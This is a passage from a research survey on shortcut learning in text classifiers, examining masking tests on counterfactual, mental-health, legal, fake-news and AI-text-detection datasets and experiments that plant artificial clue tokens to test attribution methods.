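O'Neill and colleagues describe the differences for mBERT as not statistically significant but do not name the test. In German, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on about 1,400 test sentences. The drop is roughly three standard errors, even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain it.

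Selection bias would matter most for counterfactuals that contain none of the listed phrases. The extended English set has 76 of them, and the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing, so the test set would contain about 15, too few to measure how well any classifier handles them. The paper gives no separate score for them.

Some individual mistakes suggest that the phrases still influenced predictions. The sentence "I must have read reviews on about 20 different models" contains "must", which is on the search list, and all three transformers labelled it as counterfactual even though the writer is describing something that happened.

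O'Neill and colleagues also tested mBERT on an earlier dataset of counterfactuals in news articles. Its MCC on the news sentences was 0.28 when trained on the basic English reviews and 0.19 when trained on the extended set. Its accuracy in the second case was 42%. Since only 11% of the news sentences are counterfactual, the model must have wrongly labelled at least 47% of all the sentences as counterfactual. The builders of the news dataset had also searched for typical counterfactual wording, so a model that treated such wording as decisive would make this kind of error. But news articles differ from product reviews in many other ways, and the researchers attribute the poor transfer to the narrow range of the reviews.

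### Later work on the same dataset

Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Topic-Aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection*, take the opposite view, that existing models rely on clue words. One of their examples is "Who would have thought a pillow could make such a difference", which mBERT wrongly labelled counterfactual. They also show that mBERT attends strongly to "if" and "would have" in another sentence that it misclassified. These few chosen examples show that the error occurs, but not how often.

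The more useful evidence comes from training with the phrases masked and scoring the models on the datasets' standard test sets. On English reviews, masked training raised mBERT's MCC from 0.72 to 0.79 and XLM-RoBERTa's from 0.73 to 0.84. It helped in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both models on reviews in three languages and on the news dataset. If the phrases had been the only useful clues, masking them during training should have made the models worse.

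The improvement does not establish that the original models relied too much on the phrases. Nguyen and Nguyen also tried backtranslation, which creates extra training sentences by translating existing ones into another language and back. Backtranslation does not mask any words, but it raised mBERT's MCC on English reviews to 0.83, more than masking did. Masking may therefore have helped partly because varied training data make a model less likely to overfit.

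Developers still use the dataset to rate general-purpose embedding models, as the guide *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes. They usually train a simple classifier on the model's vectors. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports a score of 90.07 on this task. A scan for eight phrases can label most of the basic English set correctly, so such a score can't count as evidence that the vectors capture counterfactual meaning without a comparison on masked text.

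### Removing illness names from forum posts

In *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa* (2020), Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran ran an early masking test on mental-health posts. They collected 17,159 Reddit posts from five forums about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, ADHD and PTSD, and from eight general forums on subjects such as music and travel. They labelled each post by its forum, using the single label "none" for all the general forums. They then altered the names of illnesses in the test posts and ran the same trained RoBERTa model again.

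| Change to the test posts | F1 on posts | F1 on titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Replace 10% of other words with synonyms | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Remove the name of the labelled illness | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Replace it with "illness" | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Replace it with another illness | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Because the model stayed fixed, these drops measure reliance more directly than the counterfactual experiment does. The synonym test also serves as a rough control. It changed 4 to 30 words per post and lowered the score by 0.03, while removing the illness name lowered it by 0.11. Synonyms disrupt a post less than gaps do, so this control is weaker than random masking, but general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

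However, the removal test probably exaggerates the model's reliance on names. Murarka and colleagues removed only the name that matched each post's label. In a post from the bipolar forum that contained both "depressed" and "bipolar", they deleted "bipolar" and left "depressed", so the only remaining clue of this kind pointed to the wrong forum. This must have happened often, because 31% of the bipolar posts mentioned depression. Removing every illness name from every post would have been a fairer test.

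Replacing the name with "illness" lowered F1 by a further 0.07, although the researchers had expected the generic word to preserve some of the meaning. Swapping in another illness lowered F1 the most, as expected, because it adds evidence for the wrong label. But an F1 of 0.57 is still far above chance for six classes of similar size. The "none" posts, which the tests left unchanged, account for part of that margin, but the model must also have used other evidence in the illness posts.

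### Forum vocabulary and condition names

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, distinguished two kinds of clue words that can appear in a post because of the forum it came from. Forum vocabulary, such as "subreddit", "mods" and "throwaway", has no bearing on anyone's health, but condition names, such as "anxiety" and "schizophrenia", might. They merged five public collections into four classes and averaged the predictions of RoBERTa and two other transformers that had extra pretraining on mental-health posts.

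| Test posts | Macro-F1 | Anxiety F1 | Depression F1 | Schizophrenia F1 | Suicidal ideation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Forum vocabulary masked | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.968 |
| Condition names masked too | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.965 |

Forum vocabulary occurred in 17.7% of the test posts, and masking it made almost no difference, so the transformers did not depend on those words. They could still recognise a forum, or one of the five source collections, by its style, as Boulila and colleagues acknowledge. Boulila and colleagues also found some schizophrenia records that read like clinical notes about a patient instead of forum posts, and they could not trace their source. A classifier could learn to associate clinical prose with schizophrenia, and masking forum words would not reveal this.

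Condition names occurred in 45.4% of the posts, and masking them lowered macro-F1 by 0.091. More than 60% of that drop came from schizophrenia, which had only 75 test posts but counts for a quarter of macro-F1. Average F1 for the other three classes fell from 0.870 to 0.825. The stable score for suicidal ideation is less impressive because 85% of the test posts belong to that class, so a program that always answered "suicidal ideation" would have an F1 of 0.92.

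Masked posts are unlike the training posts, so Boulila and colleagues prefer to test on unmasked posts that name no condition. These make up 54.6% of the test posts, and the transformers had a macro-F1 of 0.792 on them. These posts are also closer to what an early-warning tool would face. But posts with and without a condition name may differ in difficulty and in their mix of labels, so the gap between 0.844 and 0.792 may not come only from reliance on names.

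The paper has no control that masks random words instead of the condition names, but another of its experiments gives some idea of what one might show. The researchers removed five random words from each of 282 posts that all three transformers had classified correctly, and the combined prediction stayed correct for 98.3% of them. It stayed correct for only 88.4% of 98 harder posts, which one of the three had misclassified.

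A bag-of-words classifier (logistic regression on TF-IDF values) had a macro-F1 of 0.748 on the unmasked posts, almost the same as the transformers' 0.753 with condition names masked. The names were available to the simpler classifier but not to the masked transformers, so the similar scores do not show that the transformers' advantage comes from recognising names. Boulila and colleagues did not report a masked score for the TF-IDF classifier, so their results cannot be used to compare how much the two kinds of model rely on names.

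### Human labels and automatic labels

If the forum's label is the problem, people could label the posts instead. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, compared human and automatic labels for detecting stress. People had labelled 715 Reddit posts and 2,863 tweets. Automatic rules had labelled another 6,218 tweets and 3,110 Reddit posts. The rules counted tweets as positive if the user had reported a mental-health diagnosis, and labelled Reddit posts based on communities and keywords.

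Hassan trained one classifier on short sequences of characters, which capture vocabulary, and another on 154 features of style, such as sentence rhythm, punctuation and negation. A third used both.

| Dataset | Characters | Style | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human labels | 0.634 | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Twitter, human labels | 0.661 | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| Reddit, automatic labels | 0.611 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
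| Twitter, automatic labels | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.567 |

Adding character sequences to the style features lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.072 with human labels but raised it by an average of 0.020 with automatic labels. Hassan concludes that vocabulary helps classifiers predict automatic labels, while writing style helps them predict human labels.

The Twitter results fit this account, but the automatically labelled Reddit posts show the same pattern as the human-labelled ones. The Twitter comparison is also confounded, because the human-labelled tweets had their stress keywords removed to make vocabulary less useful. This would put a classifier based on vocabulary at a disadvantage on those tweets whoever had labelled them. The style features also depend partly on vocabulary, since 110 of the 154 come from lists of words about subjects such as emotion and social life.

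Hassan's masks hide whole categories of language, so they don't require a list of clue words. One replaces each word with its part of speech, so "I feel hopeless" becomes "pronoun, verb, adjective". Another keeps only content words, such as nouns and main verbs, which carry most of the topic. A third keeps only function words, such as "the" and "but". A control scrambles the parts of speech. The macro-F1 scores of the style classifier on the human-labelled datasets follow.

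| What remains of the text | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.739 | 0.701 |
| Parts of speech | 0.734 | 0.666 |
| Content words | 0.724 | 0.652 |
| Function words | 0.736 | 0.603 |
| Scrambled control | 0.742 | 0.621 |

The style classifier performs only slightly worse when it sees just parts of speech, which Hassan takes as a sign that it does not depend mainly on particular words. On Reddit, though, the classifier did as well on the scrambled control as on the full text, so the test cannot show which kind of language matters there. Hassan explains that scrambling preserves how often each part of speech occurs, which may be enough for the classifier.

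The Twitter results are more informative. Parts of speech in their original order scored 0.045 higher than the scrambled control, so their order seems to help. Function words alone scored slightly below the control, which does not support the idea that they provide most of the signal. The study reports no masking results for the automatically labelled datasets, so it cannot show whether hiding content words hurts performance more when the labels come from a keyword or forum. That comparison would be the most direct test of Hassan's hypothesis.

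### Separating forum habits from real evidence

The four studies differ in who assigned the labels and in what they can compare with the masked score.

| Study | Source of the labels | Model scored on masked text | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Neill and colleagues | Linguists | Retrained with masking | Different kinds of classifier |
| Murarka and colleagues | Forums | Original model | Synonym replacement |
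| Boulila and colleagues | Mostly forums | Original models | Posts that name no condition |
| Hassan | People, for the masking test | Not specified | Scrambled parts of speech |

O'Neill and colleagues can show that the task is learnable without certain words, while Murarka and colleagues and Boulila and colleagues can show that a trained model was using them. Neither result establishes whether an illness name was a bad reason for the label. People who post in a schizophrenia forum have an obvious reason to mention schizophrenia, but some may be asking about a relative, in which case the name only reflects where they posted. If someone writes that a doctor has diagnosed them with schizophrenia, the name is strong evidence about their health. In both cases, masking hides the word, and the forum label marks the model's original answer as correct.

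To tell the two apart, a tester needs labels that do not depend on the forum, and posts that name the condition when it is absent or show it without naming it. Hassan's human-labelled and automatically labelled datasets include some posts of this kind. One is a product advertisement tagged "#Stress", which the character-based classifier labelled as distress. Another describes having nothing left after paying hospital bills, and the same classifier missed it because the writer used no obvious stress words. In a review of 800 posts, the style classifier corrected 195 of the character-based classifier's false alarms and 58 of its misses. Hassan chose posts on which the classifiers disagreed, so these counts are not error rates. The review does identify texts on which a vocabulary shortcut gives the wrong answer, which a fall in score under masking cannot do.

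## Masking tests on texts that reveal their label or source

Some texts contain their own label. A court's judgment normally states who won, so a classifier that reads the whole judgment can "predict" the outcome by finding that statement. Over a hundred papers have claimed to predict court outcomes from legal text, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), but many gave the model text that included the verdict. The few that withheld the verdict achieved much lower accuracy.

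A tester who knows the labels already knows many of the words to mask, and so has less need to search for clue words by counting. The difficulty is catching every form in which the answer appears. In two datasets for predicting which statute applies to a case, some case descriptions cited the statute's number. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes replacing every number in the text with a fixed character. This blunt remedy also hides dates, ages and sums of money, some of which may be legitimate evidence.

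In British employment cases, the words that reveal the label often form a phrase, such as "was unfairly dismissed". *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) compares claims in which annotators found such phrases with claims in which they found none. All but one of the standard classifiers did substantially better when the phrases were present. The exception was a bag-of-words classifier restricted to single words, whose scores differed by only 0.01, probably because the separate words reveal little about the label. Claims with and without these phrases may differ in other ways, so masking the phrases and running the same classifiers again would give stronger evidence of whether the classifiers rely on them.

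### Court registries that print the answer

Ovcharov ran that kind of test on Multi-Legal-Bench, a benchmark of published court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Its labels come from the registries' records, and its tasks include identifying the type of court, the form of the document and the area of law. In many decisions, the answer appears near the top. For example, a Polish judgment has the heading "WYROK" ("judgment"), which is also one of the labels a model can choose for the document's form.

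To measure how much label names in a text reveal about its label, Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that looks for them in the first 1,500 characters and chooses the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it chooses the most common label. On the Dutch judgment form task, which is to tell a court's ruling ("uitspraak") from an advisory opinion ("conclusie"), the scan was right 96% of the time. It beat the majority baseline on six tasks in all.

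Some of the giveaways were artefacts of data collection. Every Lithuanian document had a header from the registry's website that gave the case type and subject. Removing the header lowered the scan's accuracy on case type from 75% to 49%. The Polish heading, by contrast, is part of the judgment itself.

Ovcharov replaced the label names and their inflected forms with [MASK], on average 6 to 10 times per document. In the Dutch documents, he also masked a code in the case number that identifies the issuing body. Nine language models, without training on the benchmark, then answered the same questions about the original and masked documents. They received the first 6,000 characters of each document.

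| Task | Majority baseline | Keyword scan, before → after masking | Median change for the nine models | Gap between best and worst model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch judgment form | 50% | 96.5% → 51.2% | −15.6 points | 0.6 → 47.6 points |
| French court type | 33% | 83.9% → 33.2% | −1.1 points | 0.8 → 7.5 points |
| Polish judgment form | 33% | 66.5% → 33.2% | −8.3 points | 6.7 → 13.5 points |
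| Czech judgment form | 50% | 56.3% → 45.8% | −15.5 points | 37.7 → 46.4 points |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 48.8% → 25.1% | −14.8 points | 25.7 → 45.4 points |
| French judgment form | 21% | 45.0% → 16.9% | −13.9 points | 23.3 → 43.1 points |

Masking significantly reduced accuracy in 39 of the 54 pairings of six tasks with nine models, according to McNemar tests. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, staying within one point of its original accuracy on five tasks and losing 4.2 points on Czech judgment form.

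The scan's score was a poor guide to how much the models relied on the names. On French court type, the scan was right 84% of the time, but masking the names lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 points, so most models had other evidence. On Polish judgment form, the models scored 67–74%, close to the scan's 66.5%. With the names masked, the scan fell to 33%, while the models still scored 57–71%. This counts against an earlier version of the paper, which concluded from the similar unmasked scores that the models were just looking up the heading. Ovcharov now attributes the models' modest scores to the difficulty of telling a judgment from a judgment with written reasons.

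### Why masking widened the gaps between models

Dutch judgment form is the clearest case. Before masking, all nine models looked almost perfect.

| Model | Accuracy on original documents | Accuracy on masked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Nova Pro | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0% | 84.4% |
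| Nemotron Super 3 | 99.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8% | 52.3% |

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose every document prints its label, a language model finds and uses the label with probability a, and otherwise it answers correctly with probability q. Its accuracy is then

a + (1 − a)q

on the original documents and q on the masked ones. If two models are equally good at finding the label, the gap between them is (1 − a)(q₁ − q₂) before masking and q₁ − q₂ after it. With a = 0.99, a gap of 47.6 points shrinks to about 0.5 points when the label is visible, close to the 0.6 that Ovcharov observed. Printed labels help weak models most, because strong models would have answered correctly anyway.

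Masking the names can change which model appears best. With the names visible, Qwen3 235B was significantly ahead of every other model on French judgment form, and Mistral Large 3 was significantly ahead on Lithuanian case type. With the names masked, Claude Sonnet 5 led by 8.8 points on the French task and 7.1 on the Lithuanian one. Model size does not explain which scores fell most, since Qwen3 235B lost 40.4 points on the Dutch task and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.0. The comparison included no GPT or Gemini models.

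Ovcharov recommends reporting a majority baseline, a keyword scan and masked scores for several models on every such task. Testing only Claude Sonnet 5 would have suggested that the printed names hardly mattered, while testing only Qwen3 32B would have suggested that the Dutch task was impossible without them.

### What the surviving accuracy measures

The masked documents still contained clues to the label. Every Dutch advisory opinion in the benchmark comes from the office of the Procurator General, and the office's name stayed visible in the metadata, so a model can recognise an opinion by who wrote it. Ovcharov thinks this is how the successful models answered, but did not mask the office's name to check. Lithuanian case numbers likewise have prefixes that go with particular types of case.

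This is why Ovcharov calls the accuracy that remains after masking an upper bound on what a task measures beyond looking up the label's name. That accuracy reflects any legal understanding, but also any other clues the mask missed. The bound holds only if masking does no other harm. If the [MASK] tokens made a document harder to read, a model could score lower than it would on intact text without label names. Ovcharov ran no random-masking control to measure such harm. Claude Sonnet 5's stable scores suggest that the masked documents still contained enough information to answer, although the gaps may have affected weaker models more.

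Models may also have memorised published decisions from their training data. Ovcharov checked this by comparing results on the original documents for decisions dated up to 2023 and decisions from 2025 onwards. All nine models did slightly worse on the recent ones, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Two were trained on data that ended before 2025, so they could not have memorised any recent decision. Their scores fell by 2.4 and 2.1 points, no more than those of several other models, so the comparison gives no sign that memorisation was important.

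The paragraph-long answers mentioned earlier inflated some of the losses, because the scoring program read only the first line of each answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 89 multi-line answers on the 997 original Lithuanian documents and 226 on the masked ones. If the program marked all the additional multi-line answers wrong because of their format, that would explain about 14 of the 18.7 points Haiku lost on case type. The true share is probably smaller, because a long answer can still have the right label in its first line. Llama 4 Maverick gave 300 more multi-line answers on French court type after masking but lost only 6.0 points, or about 60 documents. Format cannot explain Haiku's loss of 33.1 points on the Dutch task, where only 16 of its 998 masked answers had more than one line.

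An earlier scoring error had a much larger effect. The program compared answers with labels spelled without accents, so it marked the correct Czech answer "usnesení" wrong for not matching "usneseni". The seven models' scores for Czech judgment form ranged from 0.3% to 74.8% before the correction and from 69.8% to 93.1% after it. Ovcharov withdrew several conclusions as a result, including the claim that models could not understand the Czech labels without examples.

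The registry's labels can also lower scores. In the French judgment form task, 165 of the 787 documents are labeled "other", but 112 of these are decisions by France's highest court that are in substance ordinary rulings ("arrêts"). No model classified more than 2.4% of the 165 correctly, and the models usually predicted "arrêt".

### Removing a thousand words from a news corpus

A text's publisher can reveal its label as effectively as a printed heading. In the Reuters corpus described earlier, known as ISOT, Verma found that the subject field, which contains a heading such as "worldnews", completely determines the label, because genuine articles all fall under two headings and fake ones under six others. A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000.

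Even without the subject field, the text still contains the agency's name, and a keyword scan for "Reuters" could classify almost the whole corpus correctly. A linear bag-of-words classifier trained on the headline and body had an F1 of 0.9935. Verma then removed "Reuters" from every article and retrained the classifier. This lowered F1 by only 0.49 percentage points, so the classifier hardly depended on the word. Removing duplicate articles lowered F1 by 0.70 points, since 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. The two steps together lowered F1 to 0.9814.

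Verma next ranked single words by the size of their learned weights, removed the strongest from the vocabulary and trained a new classifier. Removing a word also removed every word pair that contained it.

| Words removed | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

Masking the first ten words lowered the classifier's score by an average of 0.056 percentage points per word, while masking the last 500 lowered it by about 0.002 per word. The masked words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agency reports, and "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from the captions and picture credits of websites. With 1,000 words masked, the classifier still kept about 84% of its advantage over a program that labels every article fake, which would have an F1 of 0.63.

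This shortcut is spread over many weak signals that can replace one another. Qwen3 32B's shortcut on the Dutch documents was concentrated in a few label names and a code, and masking them removed about 95% of its advantage over the majority baseline. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Verma trained a new classifier after each deletion, while Qwen3 32B stayed the same. Masking the same 1,000 words only in the test articles would probably have reduced the performance of Verma's original classifier more.

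Other results suggest that the signal is spread over many words. Headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.9265, and a classifier trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached 0.9334. Verma concludes that the classifier had learned the publishers' style. The deletion curve is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because the two classes also cover different topics. The signal could in principle also include some evidence about whether the articles are true.

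### Testing on new topics and new publishers

To identify the signal, Verma trained classifiers on some subject headings and tested them on others. For example, the genuine articles came from the US politics section in training and the world news section in the test. The classifiers included DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and the linear classifier that had scored best on validation data, a part of the corpus reserved for choosing between models.

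After the change of topic, only 11.9% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46.1% before. Verma therefore reports average precision as well as F1. To calculate it, the tester ranks the articles from most to least likely to be fake according to the model, finds the precision at the position of each fake article, and averages the results. This measures how well the model ranks the articles without needing a cut-off between "fake" and "real".

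| Measure | Selected linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random test set | 0.9905 | 0.9993 |
| Average precision, random test set | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Average precision, new topics | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| F1, new topics | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
| F1, new topics with the original mix of labels | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random test set, but on new topics it lost 12.9 points of average precision, against 5.2 for the linear classifier, and labelled nearly every article fake. Its F1 on validation data had been 0.9995 because that data came from the same topics as the training articles, so the score did not show how poorly it would do on new ones.

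Average precision depends on the mix of labels, but Verma treats it as unaffected. Suppose a model ranks four articles in the order fake, real, fake, real. The precision is 1 at the first fake article and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83. If each real article is duplicated, the order becomes fake, real, real, fake, real, real, and the average falls to 0.75, although the model is no worse at telling the classes apart. Some of the 5.2 and 12.9 points must therefore come from the scarcity of fake articles.

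The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one, which is 0.75 in both versions of the example. The linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, and DistilBERT's fell from 1.0000 to 0.9654. DistilBERT still lost more, but both models ranked the new articles well. Much of the sharp drop in DistilBERT's F1 came from a badly placed cut-off.

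The size of DistilBERT's disadvantage also depends on the linear model chosen for comparison. Logistic regression's average precision fell 9.7 points to 0.9018. DistilBERT averaged 0.861 over five training runs, and its best run, at 0.9232, beat logistic regression but not the selected linear classifier. Only DistilBERT's input included punctuation and digits. This may have helped it on the random test set, but punctuation is part of a publisher's style and could have given DistilBERT more clues that failed on new topics. Verma argues instead that the extra input could only help DistilBERT.

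With the original mix of labels restored, the selected linear classifier had an F1 of 0.9914 on later articles, about the same as on the random test set, presumably because the publishers' styles changed little over the period. By contrast, three models trained on ISOT did little better than chance on the short political claims in LIAR, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 (chance is 0.5).

In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a model can recognise publishers. They used the NELA collection, which gives every article the reliability rating of the site that published it. They shuffled the ratings among the sites, so that a site's label no longer depended on its reliability. A classifier could then succeed only by working out which site, or at least which group of sites, an article came from. RoBERTa was 95.04%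 accurate with the shuffled labels, compared with 96.94% with the real ones.

This experiment shows that RoBERTa could identify the sites, but not that it did so when trained on the real ratings. A second test, in which no site appeared in both the training and test sets, supports the conclusion that it did. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to an average of 80.36% across five such splits, ranging from below 60% to over 90%. The classifier did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label, so part of the remaining accuracy may have come from recognizing style.

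The site was easier to identify from a whole article than from a headline. With shuffled labels, RoBERTa was 74.37% accurate on headlines alone, about 21 points lower than on the full text. Each extra paragraph can show more of a publisher's habits.

### Stock phrases in AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have a similar weakness, since the human and machine texts in a dataset usually come from different sources. Chatbots often introduce their work, and dataset builders may forget to remove the introduction. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a popular benchmark for these detectors. They found phrases such as "Here is" at the start of 94.7% of the texts written by Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model. Including refusals and other giveaways raised the share to 98.5%. They found only eight stock openings among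 about 14,000 ChatGPT texts.

Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa to tell Claude's texts from human ones, which it did with 99.9% accuracy. They then added one sentence to the start of 560 human texts: "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:". The detector labelled 492 of them AI-written, so its accuracy on these texts was 12.1%. They removed the stock phrases from the training data and trained a new detector, which labelled 97.1% of the altered human texts correctly.

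Removing the phrases from test texts might not have exposed this weakness, because the phrases could be enough for a prediction without being needed for it. In another experiment, Dingfelder and Riess trained a detector on abstracts that still had their stock phrases and tested it on other kinds of text. Its accuracy was 80.7% on the original texts and 80.5% on cleaned ones. The small difference makes the phrases seem harmless, but the test texts were unlike the training abstracts, and some may have had no stock phrase to remove.

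Removing the phrases from the training data made the detector much harder to fool with that sentence, but did not improve its performance on other kinds of text. A detector trained on cleaned abstracts was 78.5% accurate on the original texts and 79.4% on the cleaned ones.

Careless cleaning can introduce a new clue. *CrisisFake* (2026) reports an example from a collection of disaster-related tweets. Removing some user names that appeared only in the AI-written posts left a retweet marker with no name after it in 10.8% of those posts and in none of the human-written ones.

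### Concentrated and diffuse shortcuts

Ten collections of scientific writing contain examples of both kinds of shortcut. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) measured 27 surface features of each text, such as the rate of commas and the average word length, without recording which words it contained. On three collections of abstracts from arXiv, a website for research papers, a linear classifier using only these features had a macro-F1 of 0.951 to 0.997. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their original files, while the AI-written ones were continuous blocks of text. In one collection, checking for a double space classified 99% of the abstracts correctly.

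This shortcut came mostly from spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes. Standardising these lowered the linear classifier's macro-F1 on the arXiv abstracts to between 0.729 and 0.752, but made almost no difference on the other seven collections. In three of those seven, human and AI writers differed in average word length, a difference that standardising the formatting cannot remove.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested whether existing detectors relied on the formatting. They gave AI-written abstracts the line breaks and punctuation style of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they applied the formatting typical of AI-written abstracts instead. The human formatting reversed one public detector's correct decisions 42–58 percentage points more often than the control did. That detector had originally recognised fewer than half of the AI-written abstracts, and those it recognised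 may have been unusually sensitive to formatting. Across all the AI-written abstracts, the human formatting lowered its average "AI-written" score by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the control did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can use such a clue only if the clue remains in its input. RoBERTa's input preserves line breaks, and the model scored at least 0.995 on the arXiv abstracts. DeBERTa, another transformer, discards line breaks during preprocessing and scored between 0.687 and 0.773. A researcher comparing the two on these abstracts might conclude that RoBERTa was much better at recognising AI writing.

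RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on four collections without the formatting difference. After training on arXiv abstracts, it assigned every text the same label, with a macro-F1 of 0.333. Standardising the formatting before training raised this to an average of 0.652. Removing this concentrated shortcut helped a lot, whereas removing stock phrases from DetectRL had not. One possible reason is that about 5% of Claude's texts had no stock opening, so the detector had to learn something else to classify them. Tu and colleagues' results on word overlap suggest that a few such exceptions can be enough.

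Whether a diffuse signal is a shortcut depends on the target concept. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard differences in style as legitimate evidence of AI authorship, because the task is to identify who wrote the text. A publisher's style is a poor substitute for the target concept in a fake-news corpus, which is whether the story is true. Masking more words will not solve the problem if the style runs through the whole article. Verma suggests changing the data instead, for example by collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet, so that true and false stories share a house style.

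## Experiments with planted clue words

When a test finds no shortcut in a real dataset, nobody can tell whether the model learned none or the test missed it without knowing what the model relied on. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for shortcuts in classifiers of film-review sentiment and found none, which they regard as the correct result. But in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT, after training on one of the same review collections, largely ignores the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

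Researchers get around this problem by planting an artificial clue word in the training texts, making it predict a label, and confirming that the trained model uses it. They can then check whether a detection method finds the word. Asking people to mark the important words would not serve the same purpose, because a model may rely on different words than people do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of importance methods, cites this as an advantage of planted clues.

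### Planting tokens and confirming that the model uses them

Bastings and colleagues wanted to evaluate the attribution methods that testers can use to choose which words to mask. These methods can produce very different rankings. For one prediction by a BERT classifier, one method ranked "eastwood" the most important word in the sentence and another ranked it the least important.

They planted three kinds of clue:

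- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label by itself.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate clues such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little without the other words. In a blog post also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example with the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". The training label for "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is negative because "zeroa" comes first. With only "zeroa" added, the sentence keeps its original positive label.

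To create such examples, the researchers copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the tokens and changed the labels to match. This made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token clues, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a strange token alone would not reveal the label.

They then built a test set in which every text contained the clue and the label depended only on the clue. Models trained with the planted examples scored at least 99.7% on it, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary test texts, planting lowered average accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. Researchers can also use these results to check a masking test. Hiding the planted tokens should lower accuracy from nearly 100% to about 50%, because the other words carry no information about the label.

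### Which methods found the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues compared four main methods on BERT and an LSTM. Gradient size measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the vector. Integrated gradients, described earlier, compares the text with a blank baseline. LIME hides many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in their study of the atheism messages.

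The researchers scored each method by precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted tokens. They checked the top word for single-token clues and the top two for the other clues, so a method that found one token of a pair scored 0.5. The table gives results for short film-review sentences.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
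|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

No method was best for both models. Gradient size also worked well for BERT on full-length film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, with precision of at least 0.87. Gradient times input found all the planted single-token clues in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on full-length reviews when the clue was a token in context. Success with a single planted word is therefore weak evidence that a method can find a combination of words.

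LIME's results also depended on what replaced the hidden words. For BERT, its precision averaged 0.83 with the unknown-word token, 0.78 with [MASK] and 0.76 with deletion across the three datasets and three kinds of clue. More than half of the gap between the unknown-word token and [MASK] comes from one case, the tokens-in-context clue in short reviews, where precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works better because, unlike [MASK], it appears during fine-tuning.

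[MASK] was more useful as the blank baseline for integrated gradients. On ordered pairs in short reviews, it gave a precision of 0.71, compared with 0.31 for a baseline of zeros. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Actor names that decide a review

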